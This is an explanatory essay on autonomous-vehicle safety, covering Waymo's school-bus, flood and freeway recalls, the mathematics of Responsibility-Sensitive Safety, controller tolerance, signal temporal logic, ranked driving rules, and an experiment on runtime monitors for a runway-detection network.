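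Before deciding, the Board looked at how often human drivers pass school buses illegally. That comparison helps show whether the fleet makes a street more dangerous, but it is a poor guide to whether a known fault needs fixing. One software change corrected more than 3,000 cars at once, which no road safety campaign can do for human drivers, so Waymo had good reason to fix the fault even if people do worse.

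### Restricting where and when the cars drive

After the San Antonio flood, Waymo narrowed its operational design domain, using weather controls and map changes to keep its cars off higher-speed roads at times and places with an elevated risk of flooding. In terms of A ⇒ G, the company left the system's response unchanged and tried to make sure A would be true.

This kind of restriction takes effect within hours and can't introduce a new software fault, but it depends on predicting the condition. A burst water main can flood a road in dry weather, and a storm can flood streets that nobody had marked as risky. In May, according to CBS News, Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets. So the restrictions of 20 April either didn't cover those streets or didn't keep the cars off them, and the company resorted to a much broader restriction.

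NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), its letter acknowledging the recall, treats the restriction as an interim remedy and requires Waymo to file an amended report describing the final one. This is right because the software still contains the response that failed in San Antonio, and a car that encounters unexpected water may fail again.

For school buses, the restriction would have been simple to define because school hours are set in advance. Austin's school district asked Waymo to stop driving while children were travelling to and from school. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo refused because it believed its software fixes were sufficient. In Waymo's defence, some of its passengers would have switched to cars with human drivers, who also pass school buses. But it refused on 5 December,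 less than three weeks after finishing the update, which was too early to know whether the fix had worked. Pausing for a few hours each school day until the end of term would have meant fewer rides, but it would have protected the children if the company was wrong.

Freeway work zones are harder to exclude. Waymo can map planned closures, but crews also close lanes at short notice after crashes, and a car that fails to recognise a closed lane can't follow an instruction to stay out of it. The freeway itself is the only boundary the car can reliably observe, so Waymo has to rule out all freeway driving to remove the hazard.

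### Whether the school bus remedy worked

Education Week (2026) reports that Austin's count of violations had reached 23 by 23 January, when the NTSB opened an investigation, and that some came after the recall. On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query on 2,895 cars to assess whether the remedy was adequate. According to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), the agency says that most of the incidents it identified occurred after Waymo had finished the update. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026.

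Both statements can be true. The faulty software was in wide use for about nine weeks before the update was complete, and the query came about 50 weeks later. If incidents had continued at the same weekly rate, about 85% of them would have come after the update. If half did, the weekly rate had fallen by more than 80%. Most incidents could therefore have come after the update whether the remedy did nothing or prevented four incidents in five. School holidays and the growth of the fleet also complicate the comparison. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), a post on a little-known blog, says that NHTSA has withheld the total number of incidents, so outsiders can't work out the rate.

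Waymo linked 12 of the citations to the original fault, all within about seven weeks, or 1.7 a week. Since March there have been perhaps 20 weeks of school. By the rule of three, no citations in 20 weeks gives a rough upper bound of 0.15 a week, less than a tenth of the earlier rate. That is good evidence of improvement if enforcement has stayed the same. But a citation requires a camera or an officer to record the violation and the police to act on it, so a car could have illegally passed a bus without being cited.

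One case from the winter suggests that a correct fix might not have been enough, because a remote agent could still give the car a wrong answer. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account, describes an empty Waymo car that encountered a loading school bus in Austin on 12 January. The car was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan answered "No", although the lights were flashing and the stop arms were out, and the car drove past. Five vehicles with human drivers also passed the bus, four of them before the Waymo car moved, and nobody was hurt.

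The software Waymo had corrected in November may have worked as intended here, because the car stopped and, as far as the account shows, didn't leave to clear the path for the bus. The new failure was that one wrong answer from a person could override a correct stop. The car would have been safer without an answer, unlike the cars in the power cut, which had waited too long for answers. A car that detects a possible school bus could stay put until its own sensors show the arm folded or the bus moving. It might then wait needlessly for a minute behind an ordinary bus, but that delay would be minor.

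The remedy removed one cause of the hazard, but an illegal pass is just as dangerous to children if it has another cause. To know whether children are safer, a developer has to count all illegal passes per encounter with a loading bus, including those the remedy didn't address. NHTSA's query should help because it will examine both the causes of the later incidents and the adequacy of the update.

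### Whether the freeway remedy worked

Waymo began returning to freeways on 25 June 2026, after updating its software. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the company's next filing lists eight incidents in closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. On 5 November, three cars drove into a work zone on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, a car in San Francisco tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately holding back traffic, and briefly drove onto the shoulder.

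California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from all the state's freeways on 11 November. A department spokesman called the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they had repeatedly entered work zones where people were present (Kelety, 2026). The department noted that the latest incidents came after Waymo had taken corrective action over the May incidents. Waymo then suspended freeway service in its other markets too.

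On 19 November Waymo filed a new recall over closed freeway lanes. According to Rivers, it covers 4,488 cars, apparently the whole fleet. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that Waymo attributes the events to unusual circumstances, without saying what they were. At the end of November Waymo was still working on a remedy and keeping its cars off freeways.

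The June remedy was not adequate for the hazard as a whole. It may have fixed what went wrong in May but left other ways for the cars to enter a closed lane. That would fit the earlier events, when the cars missed ramp signs in April and drove between cones in May. The new filing's list starts on 1 October, so the cars may have driven on freeways for about 14 weeks without a similar event, and then had 11 within six weeks. Waymo hasn't explained the increase. It might be due to more roadworks, more freeway driving (service in Austin started in September) or another software release.

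The events also come in clusters, with five on 19 April, seven on 18 May, and three each on 5 and 9 November. Cars that run the same software tend to make the same mistake at the same closure. A period without such events is therefore weaker evidence of safety than the mileage suggests, because the strength of the evidence depends on how many different closures the cars have met, and a second car that passes the same cones safely adds almost none. Clustering also makes a quick response valuable, because the company can reroute the other cars once the first enters a closed lane, provided that it notices within minutes.

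Waymo filed another recall the same day, covering junctions where police or other emergency staff direct traffic by hand. It came after a collision in which a car had followed an officer's directions until something briefly blocked its view of the officer. Cruise's car had also lost track of a person its sensors could no longer see properly. In both cases, the software needed to treat the last clear observation as valid until it had evidence otherwise. Waymo had completed its software update on 6 November, before filing the recall.

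### What Waymo's crash record can show

Waymo's overall record looks very good. The company claims 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, and the Los Angeles Times cites its data from 170 million driverless miles as showing that it is 13 times safer in crashes involving pedestrians. Waymo makes the comparison itself, measuring its fleet's crashes per mile against a benchmark for human drivers that it considers statistically comparable. The result depends on how well that benchmark matches the roads and times at which its cars drive.

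The Los Angeles Times' own analysis of federal data, in *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways*, gives the claim some support. It found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles is falling, even though the number of crashes in Los Angeles tripled last year as the fleet grew. Raw counts are much less useful without the miles each company drove. Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026) reports that Waymo cars were involved in 536 of the 572 autonomous-vehicle crashes in California in 2026 up to 19 November, which may show only that Waymo has most of the cars.

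An accurate average can hide a serious hazard that arises only in rare conditions. Suppose that human drivers have one serious crash per million miles and Waymo's cars have 95% fewer. Over 170 million miles, human drivers would have 170 serious crashes and Waymo's cars 8.5. Now suppose that one mile in 10,000 runs through a freeway work zone, and that Waymo's cars are ten times as dangerous there as human drivers. Those 17,000 miles would add 0.17 expected crashes, lowering the overall reduction from 95% to 94.9%. The change in the average would be easy to miss, but the extra risk would fall mainly on road workers, who gain little from safer taxi rides elsewhere.

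Crash records don't include near misses. Waymo reported no collisions from the original school bus fault or from the 11 recent closed-lane events, but this is only limited reassurance about severity. Even if the 11 events were independent, the absence of collisions would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a collision rate of almost one in four such events.

The average is also weak evidence about freeways. Waymo had driven more than 100 million miles by July 2025, four months before it opened freeway rides to the public, so most of the 170 million miles predate that service. Its cars could be far safer than human drivers on city streets but no safer on freeways, and the average would look much the same.

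Supporters of the company can fairly argue that the average still matters. If Waymo's cars are also much safer on open freeway, a ban moves passengers into cars that crash more often, and it could injure more people than it protects. Testing that argument requires crash rates for freeways alone and estimates of how often the cars enter closed lanes and how often such an entry would hit somebody. Before it lifts the ban, the department requires narrower evidence, showing that Waymo's cars can detect and respond to work zones, emergency vehicles and other situations on the road. Waymo is still testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel, and it could stage closures on a test track with different cones, signs and lighting.

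## Responsibility-Sensitive Safety: a driving rule with its assumptions written out

Several of the failures described above came from assumptions missing from the specification, such as that the ground under a lunar lander would be level or that a remote assistant would be free to answer. Mobileye, an Israeli maker of driver-assistance systems, has published driving rules that state such assumptions as numbers. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) calls these rules Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). A mathematical proof shows that if the numbers hold and a car obeys the rules, its driving decisions will not cause a collision.

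The three researchers wanted a proof because they thought test driving could never provide enough evidence. They estimated that human drivers have one fatal accident per million hours of driving, aimed for a rate a thousand times lower, and calculated that demonstrating that rate would take about 30 billion miles of driving. The rule of three gives a higher requirement of 90 billion miles without a death.

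RSS has five rules. A car must not hit another from behind, cut in recklessly or force its right of way. It must take care where its view is blocked, and it must avoid an accident if it can do so without causing another. The first rule has the simplest mathematics and shows how the others work.

### The safe following distance

Two cars drive along a straight lane. The front car brakes as hard as the rule allows for, at the worst possible moment, when the rear car is still accelerating. The rear car needs enough room to stop anyway. The calculation uses these quantities:

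- v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars.
- ρ is the response time, from the moment the front car brakes until the rear car does.
- a is the highest acceleration of the rear car during the response time.
- b_min is the weakest braking that the rear car will then apply.
- b_max is the hardest braking that the rule allows for in the front car.

During the response time, the rear car covers v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² and reaches a speed of v_r + ρ·a. Braking from that speed takes another (v_r + ρ·a)²/(2·b_min). The front car meanwhile travels v_f²/(2·b_max) before it stops, which gives the rear car that much extra room. The safe distance is the difference between the two stopping distances:

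d = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + ρ·a)²/(2·b_min) − v_f²/(2·b_max),

or zero if that is negative.

Suppose both cars travel at 20 metres per second (45 mph), the response time is 0.5 seconds, a is 3 m/s², b_min is 4 m/s² and b_max is 8 m/s². The four terms are 10.0 + 0.4 + 57.8 − 25.0, so the safe distance is about 43 metres, or a little over two seconds at that speed.

Unlike RSS, existing emergency braking systems typically react when the time to collision (the gap divided by the difference in speed) falls below one or two seconds (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2018, *Vision Zero*). If one car follows at 10 m/s behind another at 9.99 m/s, a two-second threshold allows a gap of just over 2 centimetres. With the braking figures above, RSS requires about 16 metres because it accounts for what the front car might do next.

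If the road is slippery and the rear car can brake at only 3 m/s², the safe distance at 20 m/s rises to about 62 metres. The proof no longer covers a car that keeps only 43 metres, and in the worst case that car hits the stationary front car at nearly 11 m/s (24 mph). The proof is still valid, but one of its assumptions is false, as with the parcel robot on the wet floor.

The front car is on the same road, so it would probably lose grip too. If both cars lose a quarter of their braking, the safe distance is 54 metres. But the rear car can't count on the front car losing grip, as *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019) explains. In snow, the front car may brake on a cleared wheel track while the rear car, slightly to one side, is on ice.

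### The proper response

In RSS, a situation is "dangerous" whenever the gap is shorter than the safe distance, even if nobody is about to crash. The rear car must then make a "proper response". During the response time, it may do anything except accelerate harder than a. After that, it must brake at b_min or harder until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. Once stopped, it must not set off while the gap is too short. The front car must not brake harder than b_max.

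The proof covers the rear car's dangerous episodes in order. The car begins at a safe distance. When the gap first becomes too short, the car still has just enough room to stop, because the formula defines the safe distance that way. The episode ends with a safe gap or a standstill, and the same argument applies to the next one. It is enough to check the gap at the start and at the end, because once the two cars have the same speed, the front one slows down faster and the gap keeps shrinking until both have stopped.

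That last step is true only if the front car brakes harder than the rear one. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues mention this condition within the proof, but not in the definition or the statement of the formula. Koopman and colleagues found that when the condition isn't met, a rear car with much better brakes can hit the front car halfway through the manoeuvre, even though its calculated stopping point is behind the front car's. In one of their cases, the original formula gives a safe distance of zero and the corrected one gives 1.4 metres. The error is small, but an engineer who copies only the definition or formula could miss the assumption, even though the rule was designed to make its assumptions explicit.

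Computer-checked proofs can expose such gaps, because the software accepts a step only if its conditions are stated. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) describes a proof of the car-following rule in KeYmaera X, a program that checks proofs about moving systems. The paper also describes translating the verified model into Python code in a way that preserves the proof, and deriving monitors that measure how closely a simulated car matches the model.

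The software works out the proper response to each car on the road separately and applies the strictest limit. This is possible because these responses never conflict on roads where all lanes have the same shape. If RSS also required a front car to speed up for a car approaching fast from behind, a car in the middle might have to accelerate and brake at once. Such contradictions arise at junctions, for which the paper adds definitions based on right of way.

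Other researchers have adapted the rule to new settings. *Safe Arrival Scheduling at Constraint Waypoints in UAM Corridors* (2026) uses the RSS distance to calculate how far apart in time air taxis should arrive at points along a shared corridor. *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) applies RSS to cars that run part of their driving software on remote computers. Network delay adds to these cars' response time, and in the example above each extra tenth of a second lengthens the safe distance by almost 4 metres.

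### Choosing the numbers

RSS doesn't set a value for b_max, the hardest that the car in front is assumed to brake. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set this and similar values, because each is a compromise between caution and traffic flow. If b_max is infinite, every car ahead is treated as able to stop on the spot, and normal traffic becomes impossible. A low b_max allows short gaps, but real drivers will sometimes brake harder than b_max.

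Longer gaps reduce traffic flow. With cars 5 metres long travelling at 20 m/s and the 43-metre gap, one lane carries about 1,500 cars an hour. Lowering b_max from 8 to 6 m/s² shortens the gap to 35 metres and raises the flow to about 1,800. With no limit on the front car's braking, the gap is 68 metres and the flow falls below 1,000.

Risk assessment enters RSS through these numbers. IEEE 2846, a standard published by the engineering body IEEE, sets out which behaviours of other road users a developer must take into account. According to an overview by IEEE (2022), a behaviour is "reasonably foreseeable" if it is technically possible and has "a credible or measurable rate of occurrence". The standard covers seven common situations, such as following another road user or approaching a junction with a blocked view. For each, it lists the quantities that need a limit, such as a pedestrian's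 speed or a driver's response time, but it gives the limits only as symbols.

A literature review that accompanies the standard gives a wide range of pedestrian speeds to choose from: averages of about 1.5 to 1.9 m/s for people walking at crossings, a maximum of 4.6 m/s for people crossing outside a crosswalk, and 12.4 m/s for a runner, which is close to the fastest sprint ever recorded. Suppose a car must be able to stop before a pedestrian 3 metres from its path could step into it, and that it reacts in 0.5 seconds and brakes at 8 m/s². If the assumed maximum pedestrian speed is 1.5 m/s, the car can pass at up to 12 m/s (27 mph). With an assumed maximum of 4.6 m/s, it must slow to 1.2 m/s, and with 12.4 m/s it can't move at all.

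IEEE describes its standard as the only one that provides a framework for acceptable risk. But the acceptable risk depends mainly on the numbers, and those are what the standard leaves blank. In early 2022, IEEE knew of only two such assumptions in regulation. A United Nations rule on automated lane keeping classed any braking demand above 5 m/s² as an emergency manoeuvre, and a German regulation let cars assume that vehicles ahead brake at no more than 10 m/s². Using the German figure instead of 8 m/s² in the example adds 5 metres to each gap and costs the lane about a tenth of its capacity. (The newer UN rules of June 2026, discussed below, use a careful driver as their benchmark.)

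Developers can look for the values in recorded traffic. In *Extraction of Road Users' Behavior From Realistic Data*, Certad, Tschernuth and Olaverri-Monreal (2023) used the standard's method to extract limits from a public dataset. However, a dataset contains few extreme events. If a developer finds no braking above 8 m/s² in 3,000 recorded stops, such braking could still occur as often as once in every thousand stops, by the rule of three. IEEE (2024) has since published a recommended practice, IEEE 3321, on how to choose and validate the values. Intel, which maintains a free software library for RSS, calls its own values "only suggestions and open for discussion" in its *Parameter Discussion*.

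Because IEEE 2846 leaves the numbers open, two cars can both follow it and still be unsafe together. Suppose one company's cars assume that the car ahead will brake at no more than 8 m/s², but another company's cars can brake at 10 m/s². If a car from the first company follows one from the second at 43 metres, an emergency stop can end in a collision at about 6 m/s (14 mph). *Compatibility and future-proof testing for multi-agent systems* (2026) notes that the standard has no procedure for checking conformity and doesn't guarantee that conforming vehicles are safe with one another. The paper develops a theory of which vehicles a test should admit so that they are all safe together, when each is tested alone against common reference situations. The choice of reference situations affects how many designs can pass and how hard those designs are to identify.

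### Safe distances from 1.4 to 727 metres

Philip Koopman, the critic of Cruise and Waymo quoted above, and his colleagues calculated how much the safe distance depends on the numbers chosen. Intel, Mobileye's parent company, supported the study, and one of the researchers worked at Intel. The team set both cars' speed at 25 m/s (56 mph) and the response time at 0.5 seconds. They divided each car's braking into classes and calculated the worst-case safe distance for every pair of classes. Some of their results follow, with braking in units of *g* (9.8 m/s²).

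| Front car's braking | Rear car 0.05–0.1 *g* | Rear car 0.3–0.4 *g* | Rear car 0.6–1.0 *g* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3–0.5 *g* | 664 m | 68 m | 9 m |
| 0.6–0.7 *g* | 682 m | 86 m | 27 m |
| 0.7–1.0 *g* | 695 m | 100 m | 41 m |
| 1 *g* or more | 727 m | 132 m | 72 m |

On ice, the distance depends mostly on the rear car's braking and hardly changes with the front car's. On a good road, the assumption about the front car's braking can nearly triple the distance, from 27 to 72 metres. The bottom row sets no upper limit on the front car's braking, so its distances are for a front car that stops instantly. Most cars can't brake harder than 1 *g*, but some with modified tyres or brakes probably can, so a developer who wants an unconditional guarantee has to use the distances in the bottom row.

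A car that always kept the following distance needed in the worst case, such as on ice, would be impractical in summer. Koopman and colleagues therefore suggest dividing the operational design domain into many smaller ones, each with its own limits and safety proof. One might cover flat, dry highway at 54 to 56 mph, and another hills with patches of ice. The car would choose among them using both direct and indirect evidence. For example, it would switch to the icy limits before a bridge when the temperature is near freezing, and slow down if a ball rolled into the street because a child might follow.

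This makes RSS usable in more conditions, but it doesn't remove the uncertainty. Each proof holds only within its domain, and the car may have chosen the wrong domain. The authors acknowledge this but argue that uncertainty is easier to handle in one place than throughout the calculation.

*VLM-CASE* (Yang, Li and colleagues, July 2026) describes a system that chooses the RSS limits from camera images. Every two seconds, a vision-language model, which interprets images and answers in text, labels the road surface ahead as dry, wet or snowy. It also classifies the weather, time of day and lighting. The software converts these labels into estimates of grip and visibility, and uses them to set RSS limits on braking and steering. Braking and steering share the available grip, so a tyre that is using grip to turn has less left for braking. A separate controller drives within those limits and updates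 its commands 20 times a second.

In simulated driving, this system completed every trial, but a conventional controller and a rival system with a vision-language model did not. Yang and colleagues removed parts of the system and found that adapting to grip and adapting to visibility each contributed. However, the limits carry a formal guarantee only if the labels are right. The labels cover only the conditions available in the simulator (with snow added by hand), so the trials couldn't show what happens on black ice, which looks like a wet road. The system also checks conditions only every two seconds, and a car at 20 m/s travels 40 metres in that time.

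### Sensor errors, cut-ins and blame

The RSS distance can be no more accurate than the measurements used to calculate it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that sensing is a separate problem and that developers can test it offline on recorded data. They also propose using at least two independent sensing systems to detect every object. If each system makes a dangerous error in about one hour in 30,000, both will make one in the same hour about once in a billion hours. Checking each system separately then takes around 100,000 hours of recordings, which is feasible.

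The arithmetic is right if the errors are independent, which is hard to ensure. Fog can weaken cameras and lidar together, and in the Cruise crash the car's own body hid the woman from the lidar sensors. The working group's web page, IEEE's *WG*, puts errors of perception and prediction outside the standard's scope. In *Vision Zero*, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues concede that failing in one dangerous situation in a hundred would be far too often for a driverless car, but they argue that a driver-assistance system with that failure rate would still prevent most crashes.

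*Architectural patterns for handling runtime uncertainty of data-driven models in safety-critical perception* (2022) considers a car that estimates the grip of the car in front. The dangerous error is to underestimate that grip, because the rear car then expects the front car to brake more gently than it can. If the rear car expects braking of at most 6 m/s² and the front car can brake at 8 m/s², the gap is 8 metres too short. Rounding every grip estimate down as a precaution would make this error more likely.

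A cut-in can make the gap too short without any mistake by the car behind. Suppose two cars are travelling at 20 m/s, and one moves in 15 metres ahead of the other and immediately brakes at 8 m/s². If the rear car reacts in 0.5 seconds and brakes at 4 m/s², it hits the front car with a speed difference of about 11 m/s (25 mph). If it brakes at 8 m/s² instead, it stops with 5 metres to spare.

Under RSS, the driver who cut in is to blame because they should have stopped moving sideways. The other car's only basic duty is not to drift towards the intruder. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues saw that this was too little, so they added a duty to take any evasive action that would prevent the crash if the other driver doesn't respond properly, provided the car doesn't breach its duties towards anyone else. In the example, it would have to brake at 8 m/s². According to Mobileye's *Responsibility Sensitive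 Safety*, the car must even break traffic rules by leaving its lane if that avoids a crash and doesn't cause another. This answers much of the objection, but the duty applies only if the car has a way to escape. To find one, the car assumes that the other vehicle will keep accelerating or braking as it is now.

The deepest objection to the model, as its name suggests, is that being blameless is different from being safe. A car can follow all five rules and still be in a crash that kills its passengers. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reply that no rule can prevent this. A car on a highway with others on every side can't escape if one of them swerves into it, and the only way to avoid such situations is not to drive. They therefore promise only that the car won't help cause a crash, and that there would be no crashes if everyone followed the rules.

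An absolute guarantee of safety is impossible, but it doesn't follow that freedom from blame is the best thing to guarantee. *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (2025) objects that RSS may assign responsibility to a vehicle that departed from the proper response and thereby helped somebody. For example, if a driver brakes at 9 m/s² to avoid hitting a child and is hit from behind, the driver is responsible under RSS because the braking exceeded b_max. A fleet that never breaks the rules could also be in many crashes, perhaps because other drivers keep filling the long gaps it leaves. The proof can rule out one class of bad decisions, but a regulator still needs crash and injury rates to know how much harm the cars do.

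### How far the conditions may deviate

A specification is more useful if its users know how wrong an assumption can be before the guarantee is lost. For following distance, they can calculate this from the formula. In the example, a car that keeps exactly 43 metres has no margin for error. At 50 metres, the guarantee still holds if the car's brakes manage only 3.6 m/s² instead of 4, or if it takes 0.68 seconds to respond instead of 0.5, but not if both happen together.

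Most systems have no such formula, so computer scientists calculate the slack from a model. *Safe Environmental Envelopes of Discrete Systems* (2023) represents the environment as a set of states with transitions between them, where each transition is something that can happen. A deviation is a set of transitions that the designers left out. The controller tolerates the deviation if the safety property still holds after those transitions are added. Only additions matter for safety, because removing transitions can't make a safe system unsafe.

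In a simple model of the parcel robot's corridor, a person is far away, near or touching the robot, and moves one stage at a time. The robot drives while the person is far away and stands still once the person is near. If an engineer adds a transition directly from "far" to "touching", to represent someone stepping out of a doorway, the robot may still be moving at the moment of contact. The robot therefore doesn't tolerate that deviation, though it does tolerate a person who turns back at the last moment or hesitates for an hour.

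The computer can examine every possible extra transition, including those that nobody imagined and that a list of scenarios would therefore omit. A model of ispace's lander whose states included the measured altitude would have covered a sudden jump of 3 km, even if no one had thought of a crater rim. But the computer can't add states that the model lacks, so it won't find a wet floor if the corridor model doesn't include one.

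*On tolerance of discrete systems with respect to transition perturbations* (2021) describes two further limits. The calculation is efficient only for requirements that must always hold, such as never moving while touching a person, and a designer still has to work out what each extra transition would mean in practice. The paper also shows how to construct a controller with a required minimum tolerance, but a more tolerant controller may allow the system to do less. For example, a robot that tolerated people stepping out of doorways would have to move slowly past every door.

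### Signal temporal logic and weaker requirements

For systems with continuous quantities such as speed and distance, engineers often write requirements in signal temporal logic, a notation for statements about how measured values change over time. If x is the gap to the car in front and d is the safe distance, the requirement to keep a safe distance for one minute is

G_[0,60] (x − d > 0).

G stands for "globally", and the brackets give the period in seconds. Another symbol, F, stands for "eventually", meaning at least once within the period. *Encoding and Monitoring Responsibility Sensitive Safety Rules for Automated Vehicles*, by Hekmatnejad, Yaghoubi and colleagues, expresses the RSS rules in this logic so that a computer can check a drive against them.

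Each formula also has a robustness value, which measures by how much a drive satisfies or violates it. For the formula above, this is the smallest value of x − d during the minute. If the car has 4 metres more than it needs at the worst moment, the value is +4, and if it is 1.5 metres too close at that moment, the value is −1.5.

*Tolerance of Reinforcement Learning Controllers against Deviations in Cyber Physical Systems* (2024) applies the idea of tolerance to controllers that learned by trial and error, whose behaviour is hard to analyse in advance. It uses a search program to look for small changes in the environment that make the controller violate its specification, and the program found such changes in a set of benchmark systems. Each one is a concrete warning about an assumption the controller relies on. A search that finds nothing is weaker evidence, since a small harmful change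 may still exist.

*Temporal Relaxation of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications for Resilient Control Synthesis* (2022) also points out that one bad violation can dominate the robustness value, so drives that differ greatly afterwards get the same score. A car that is 1.5 metres too close for half a second gets the same −1.5 as one that tailgates for the whole minute. The paper instead relaxes the timing of requirements, so a controller that can't meet a deadline aims to miss it by as little as possible.

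The cut-in shows why relaxing in time can be better. With a gap of 15 metres where 43 are required, the robustness value is about −28 and no controller can satisfy the original formula. Reducing the required distance by 28 metres would make it achievable, but would then permit tailgating indefinitely. A better version allows the gap to be too short for a limited time:

G_[0,60] (x < d → F_[0,3] (x ≥ d)).

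In words, whenever the gap is too short, it must be safe again within three seconds. If the car that cut in holds its speed, the rear car can easily meet this requirement. Braking at 4 m/s² restores a safe gap 1.7 seconds after the cut-in, including the response time, and braking gently at 2 m/s² restores it after 2.7 seconds. The gap recovers quickly because the safe distance also shrinks as the rear car slows.

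The weaker requirement is better than switching the rule off whenever it can't be met, because it still sets a definite limit that a monitor can check. But it needs its own risk assessment, because until the gap recovers, the car is at risk if the vehicle ahead stops suddenly. Gentle braking lengthens that period by a second but gives the driver behind more time to react.

### Ranked rules

Sometimes a car can't follow all its rules at once, so its designers must decide which rules take priority. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019) describes a method that the self-driving company nuTonomy used. A rulebook is a set of rules with an order of priority. Each rule has a measure of how badly a planned path violates it. A path that violates a higher-priority rule less ranks first, even if it violates lower-priority rules more. Designers can keep a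 general rulebook and add regional rules, such as which side of the road to drive on.

The order doesn't have to rank every pair of rules. *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021) explains that two rules may be ranked, equal or incomparable, with "incomparable" meaning that the rulebook doesn't specify which is more important. Leaving two rules incomparable can accurately reflect a lack of agreement in society, but the car still has to do something when they conflict.

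Waymo's school bus fault came from such a gap, because the software didn't always rank waiting for the bus above clearing its path. If the rules had been in a rulebook, a program could have listed every unranked pair, and engineers could have checked whether a car might ever face both at once. Six rules make only 15 pairs, but 200 make 19,900, so engineers would need simulation to find the conflicts that matter.

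A strict ranking can also produce absurd results. If staying in the lane ranks above comfort, the car will brake violently rather than briefly touch a lane marking. Designers can avoid this by making the higher rule tolerate small violations, but someone then has to choose how small, as with b_max. Even a perfect ranking depends on perception. The Waymo cars that missed the closure signs in Phoenix would have driven onto the closed freeway no matter how highly their software ranked the rule against it.

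## Detecting that conditions have changed: an experiment on runway landing

An aircraft on final approach can use a camera to find the runway and calculate its own position from where the runway appears in the image. The software that finds the runway is a neural network, which learns from example images because nobody can write down what every runway looks like in every light. Engineers therefore can't prove that the network is right, whereas Mobileye's researchers could do so for a rule about following distance. Engineers can, however, add a monitor that tries to detect when the network's answers are unreliable. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) tested three kinds of monitor on this task in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, and counted both the wrong answers the monitors caught and the right answers they rejected.

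According to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues, 2026), a runway several kilometres away may be less than ten pixels wide in the image. An error of more than two pixels in locating its corners can shift the estimated position by hundreds of metres.

### Three things a monitor can check

- An ODD monitor checks whether the operating conditions lie within the operational design domain. It can compare the aircraft's position and attitude with fixed limits, using sensors other than the camera, and its rules are simple enough for engineers to verify in advance.
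- A training-data monitor checks whether an image resembles those from which the network learned. Researchers call images that don't "out-of-distribution".
- A model monitor looks for signs of failure in the network's internal states or outputs, such as low confidence or a runway that vanishes from one image to the next. Researchers call inputs that the network gets wrong "out-of-model-scope".

None of these checks can replace the others. An aircraft may be well within its ODD while the camera shows a kind of runway that was missing from the training images. The network may also fail on an image that looks ordinary, or handle an unfamiliar one correctly. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that researchers have relied too much on resemblance to the training data. In their experiments, the monitor that was best at spotting unfamiliar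 images was not always the best at catching the network's errors.

### The images and the monitors

Dario and colleagues used LARD, a public collection of runway images. They defined the ODD as a clear daylight approach to a single, fully visible runway with distinctive markings. The aircraft also had to be inside a "landing cone", between about 150 metres and 5.6 kilometres from the runway, on a descent path of 2.2 to 3.8 degrees and no more than 4 degrees to either side. Only 64% of the 12,212 training images fell within the cone, although other researchers had already checked the collection against such an ODD. The team discarded the rest, trained a small object-detection network on images of 22 runways, and tested it on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 others.

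The ODD monitor checked only the landing cone because the collection has no weather data. The training-data monitor measured each image's brightness, saturation, amount of edges and entropy (how varied its pixel values are), and rejected the image if any of the four was extreme compared with the training images. The model monitor used values from the network's last layer before the output. The team had grouped the values from correct detections in training and recorded each group's range. The monitor rejected any detection whose values fell outside all of these ranges.

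The team compared the monitors using simplified versions of three measures from *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues, 2022). "Safety gain" is the share of all images where the network was wrong and the monitor rejected its answer. "Residual hazard" is the share where the network was wrong and the monitor accepted its answer, and "availability cost" is the share where the network was right but the monitor rejected its answer. An answer counted as wrong if the network missed the runway, marked one that wasn't there or located the runway too inaccurately.

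| Monitors | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Wrong answers among those rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20.2% | 0 | – |
| ODD | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 22% |
| Training data | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 21% |
| Model | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 38% |
| ODD and training data | 7.4% | 12.7% | 27.5% | 21% |
| ODD and model | 7.4% | 12.7% | 20.3% | 27% |
| Training data and model | 7.1% | 13.1% | 20.2% | 26% |
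| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 24% |

The last column follows from the published figures by division.

Together, the monitors caught nearly half of the network's errors. Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors complement each other, since their combined gain of 9.7% is close to the 12.7% total of their separate gains. The combined gain is smaller because the monitors caught some of the same errors.

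However, the combined monitors rejected 41% of all images. Rejecting that many at random would have achieved a safety gain of 8.2%, so most of the gain came from rejecting a lot of images. Among the images that all three monitors accepted, the network was still wrong 18% of the time, compared with 20% without any monitor. Only the model monitor was much better than chance at picking out errors, and 38% of the answers it rejected were wrong.

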